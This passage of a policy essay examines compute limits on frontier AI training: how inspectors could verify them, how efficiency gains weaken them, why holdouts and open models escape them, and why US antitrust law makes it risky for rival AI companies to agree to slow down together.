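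All four cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. People remember UL because it lasted, but they would have largely forgotten a testing laboratory that closed after three years because no insurer cared about its mark. Asilomar is famous partly because scientists so rarely stop their own work. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public already distrusted, so even Responsible Care is weak evidence of how an industry with a good reputation would behave. Less famous programmes have a mixed record. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues cite work that found no better environmental performance among ski resorts in Sustainable Slopes, a voluntary programme, and conflicting studies on whether 33/50, a federal programme to cut toxic emissions, achieved anything.

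Researchers also study what they can measure. The law made every large chemical plant report its emissions, including plants outside Responsible Care, and without those reports King and Lenox could not have shown that the programme's members were improving no faster than non-members. They thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Frontier AI is one of those industries for now, because the state laws on reporting incidents are new and nobody has a comparable record of how often each company's models cause harm.

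## Limits on computing power and companies that do not join

The computing power that goes into AI models is easier to measure than the harm they cause. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by how long they ran. A compute limit is a ceiling on the computing power that a developer may use to train or run a model. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 instead set thresholds, and a developer that crosses one can carry on but takes on extra duties.

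### How inspectors would check a limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. It is meant to stop anyone building AI that far surpasses humans until researchers know how to make it safe. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. This limit is low by current standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

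Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and inspections. They would then track new chips from the factory, which is easier because few companies make them. Finally, inspectors in the data centres would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A small hidden cluster of 16 H100s, running at half their rated speed, would need about two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations. But it would pass 10^22 in about a week, so the rule on medium-sized runs would be much easier to evade.

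An auditor can check for undeclared training runs without learning what a company is working on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use.

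### Why a voluntary body might not ask for a limit

A voluntary body can check only what its members show it. METR's staff at OpenAI could probably confirm the size of the training run they are assessing, but they couldn't search for a data centre that OpenAI hadn't mentioned. Scher and colleagues themselves think that voluntary registration of chips would fail, because some owners would refuse and the rest wouldn't trust each other. If a member exceeded the limit on computing power, the body could expel it, but the company would then no longer be bound by the limit.

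Members would also lose ground to holdouts, the developers that never join or that leave. In the two-laboratory game, a careful company earns less than a hasty rival, and a holdout hasn't promised to be careful. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, another country's developers would probably catch up in a couple of years. A pact among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could gain less time than either, because it wouldn't bind even their American rivals.

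A fixed ceiling also weakens as developers find better training methods and data, which let them reach the same capability with fewer operations. If efficiency triples each year, 10^26 operations will achieve in one year what now takes 3 × 10^26, and in two years what now takes 9 × 10^26. To keep models at today's level, the body would have to cut the ceiling to about 1.1 × 10^25 within two years. Each cut would require a new agreement among the companies.

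Published estimates of the rate vary widely. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated in 2020 that the computing power needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition model had halved every 16 months. In a 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues put the halving time at about eight months, with a 95% range of roughly five to 14 months. Scher and colleagues round their central estimate to a threefold gain each year, and in January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold.

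| Estimate | Gain per year | What 10^26 operations buy after two years, in today's operations | Years until 10^24 operations buy what 10^26 buy today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 times | 2.8 × 10^26 | 8.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 3.3 × 10^26 | 7.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | about 3 times | 9 × 10^26 | 4.2 |
| Amodei | 4 times | 1.6 × 10^27 | 3.3 |
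| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 2.8 × 10^27 | 2.8 |

The two studies measured how well models recognise images or predict text. Progress in hacking or biology may be faster or slower. Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress at once.

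A ceiling on computing power can still slow development a great deal, even as efficiency gains weaken it. Belfield thinks the largest training run could be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, or nearly fourfold growth a year. If training runs quadruple and efficiency triples each year, developers will have the equivalent of 144 times today's computing power after two years, compared with nine times under a ceiling at today's level. Efficiency gains are therefore a better reason to revise a ceiling regularly than to reject one.

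Scher and colleagues would respond to improvements in AI methods by restricting research on them. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. But governments would have to interview scientists and monitor their work. That goes well beyond counting chips, and a voluntary body could not do it.

A ceiling on training has another gap, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, because a developer can get more out of a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one go might take only 10^24 in one that uses more computing power when it runs. None of the thresholds he reviews, including the EU's, covers this.

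### The case for a limit

Belfield argues that regulators should use computing power because they need something they can measure before a model exists. Developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then someone may have stolen it. The largest training runs are also hard to hide because by 2030 one might need five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people.

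Few companies would have to follow the rules. Belfield expects governments could concentrate on five to ten developers. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that governments control to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons has six to 59 manufacturers.

Belfield would start with national regulation for training runs above 10^26 operations. A company would notify the government before such a run, and later submit a risk assessment. Eventually it might need approval, first to train the model and then to release it. Auditors would check how large data centres were using their chips. A company that refused to take part couldn't accumulate enough advanced chips to train a frontier model. This is a much stronger incentive than a voluntary body can offer, because a developer can still train a frontier model without a certificate.

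Belfield's threshold would trigger scrutiny, not a ban. He expects governments to raise it over time so that it covers only the few largest training runs, which keeps the burden on small developers low. But as methods improve, models below the threshold could be as dangerous as those regulators once examined, so regulators would need a second trigger based on what models can do. Belfield accepts that his case would be weaker if algorithms improved a lot, if bigger training runs stopped producing better models, or if developers could spread a run across many sites.

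Scher and colleagues argue that softer measures fail for a more basic reason, which is that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. Although a test might show that a model is dangerous, no test could yet show that a superintelligent one is safe. They also want development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control everyone who could run it. The companies can't stop by themselves, since each expects the others to continue.

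They acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors, and create powers that governments could abuse. But they think a race would concentrate power even more dangerously, in the hands of whoever controlled the first superintelligence. They also admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

Whether limits on computing power are worth their drawbacks depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether better testing could prevent one. But Scher and colleagues are right that testing alone cannot stop a race, because companies can agree with a tester's public warning that they are all moving too fast and still keep going.

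A body that won't ask for a limit on computing power could still do useful work by testing ways to verify chip use or helping companies report the size of their training runs in a common format. Scher and colleagues' staged plan begins with transparency and confidence-building, so a future agreement could build on this work even if the body never campaigned for one.

### Holdouts in China, open models and other firms

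Even governments with legal powers have trouble controlling chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The department did not issue a rule on Chinese developers renting restricted chips in data centres abroad until 16 November. That month it also placed trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that its agents had investigated for suspected smuggling.

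A voluntary body can't withhold chips from anyone, so it would have to persuade Chinese developers to join. Some might, since Zhipu signed the Seoul promises. But Amodei's September essay called for American companies to slow down and for the United States to widen its lead over China, and Chinese developers have little reason to accept rules meant to keep them behind. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit for agreeing to slow* reports that the state newspaper China Daily described his proposal as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

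Openly released models are a different problem, because a later agreement can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. In July 2026 most of the biggest AI companies, but not Anthropic, signed a letter by Nvidia's Jensen Huang supporting such models, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026).

Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models while they run. For 15 of them, the underlying technology is already in commercial use, but they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. He found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Someone who retrains a model can remove the safeguards inside it. Controls on the platform that hosts the model may survive retraining, but a model on a private computer has no such platform.

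A self-regulatory body works with companies that cooperate, so it can use many of these methods on its members' services. It can't reach a hostile state, a criminal who has retrained an open model, or a developer who refuses to install the controls.

Some holdouts are ordinary companies in the same country. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the White House accord's controls don't appear to apply to the wider industry. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't cover every developer either, since it applies only to those training models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If training efficiency triples in a year, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation models with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations and stay below the act's threshold.

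Cloud companies could pressure holdouts by refusing to rent them large numbers of chips. But if several agreed to refuse, a court might treat their agreement as an illegal boycott.

### Why rivals may not be free to slow down together

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations next year, a competition lawyer might see it as similar to three steelmakers agreeing to cap production. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including price-fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal "per se", without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

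If a court classed an agreement as a bare limit on output, a safety motive probably wouldn't make it lawful, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe work.

European law can be just as strict. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for their part in collusion among German carmakers, who had avoided competing to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. If AI companies promised each other not to exceed a safety standard, they could face a similar charge.

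In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits. Holland & Knight say these could cover computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that some coordination might need government mediation or antitrust waivers. A compute limit among rivals would be one of the riskiest agreements under antitrust law, because it directly restricts what each company can develop.

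Much safety work carries less antitrust risk than an agreement among rivals to slow development. A company can decide on its own to slow down, and rivals can fund safety research together while setting their own schedules. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests using that statement as a model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities and incidents. But the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

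A shared test falls somewhere in between. If an independent body publishes the test and each company decides what to do with its score, the legal risk is probably modest. If the companies agree not to release any model until it passes, they have restricted output, though they could argue that the restriction is a reasonable safety measure.

Private lawsuits add to the risk. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs cite the executives' public support for Amodei on the day he published, and a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone, according to Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية*.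 They accept that AI development should slow for safety but object to companies arranging this in private.

The case looks weak unless the plaintiffs can prove the companies made an agreement, because executives can support the same idea in public without promising each other anything. A signed pact on pace would prove an agreement. Plaintiffs who win such cases can recover three times their losses, so a company's lawyers might reject a pact even if they expected to win.

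### Cohere's "cartel" charge

In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published the day after Amodei's essay, the company's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the largest laboratories of using fear to win control over everyone else and called them a "cartel by any other name". Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to a few dominant American companies writing them while also deciding how fast the technology advances.

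One of his precedents is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three agencies a special status without publishing criteria for earning it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. His other example is the European Union's 1985 exemption for carmakers, who had argued that cars were so complex and dangerous that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

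Responding to wider antitrust concerns, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that companies in other industries, such as airlines, help each other on safety. He said the talks with Anthropic and Google needed no antitrust waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Sam Altman likewise said OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption or a law. These are good answers on sharing safety information, but not on a joint slowdown. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a joint slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call this request a "ruse".

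Gomez runs a smaller competitor, so he would gain if the leaders lost control of the rules. But the rating-agency example is a serious warning for the planned Standards Authority, which is meant to certify auditors. The authority would repeat the mistake if it certified three firms and never said how a fourth could qualify. Published criteria and open membership would address much of his complaint about standards, but not his objection to the largest companies setting the pace.

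The Cohere CEO's alternative is also hard to achieve at present. He wants governments and the public to set rules in consultation with industry, yet he praised President Trump for opposing self-regulation (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Trump had also dismissed the need for guardrails, so blocking the private body wouldn't have produced a public one.

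### Guidance and exemptions up to December 2026

The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). After Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and compared them to "moat digging", meaning that an exemption would protect the leading companies from challengers.

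Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law left room for work on safety, and he offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. Two former officials, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. A company can already request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. The letter could reassure the Standards Authority's founders, but wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

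A panel of antitrust experts took a similar view in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One panellist warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition, because the Supreme Court's ruling against the engineers may forbid it.

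Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. It wouldn't cover an agreement to slow down. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* cites a Bloomberg report that the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill. The House passed its version, but as of early November the Senate had not begun debating its own, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

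On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance on how companies should use AI and comply with existing law, in which it said it would not be a "general regulator" of the technology (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). There still seems to be no official guidance on whether AI companies may agree on the pace of development, and no exemption that would let them do so.

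Companies have one fairly safe way to seek a common pace, which is to jointly ask the government for a law. American antitrust law generally protects rivals who do this, even if the law they want would restrict competition. Once a law sets a limit, each company can obey it without making an agreement with the others. A safety body that renounces both lobbying and compute limits can't help companies seek such a law, and if it arranges a private agreement instead, it may expose its members to lawsuits.
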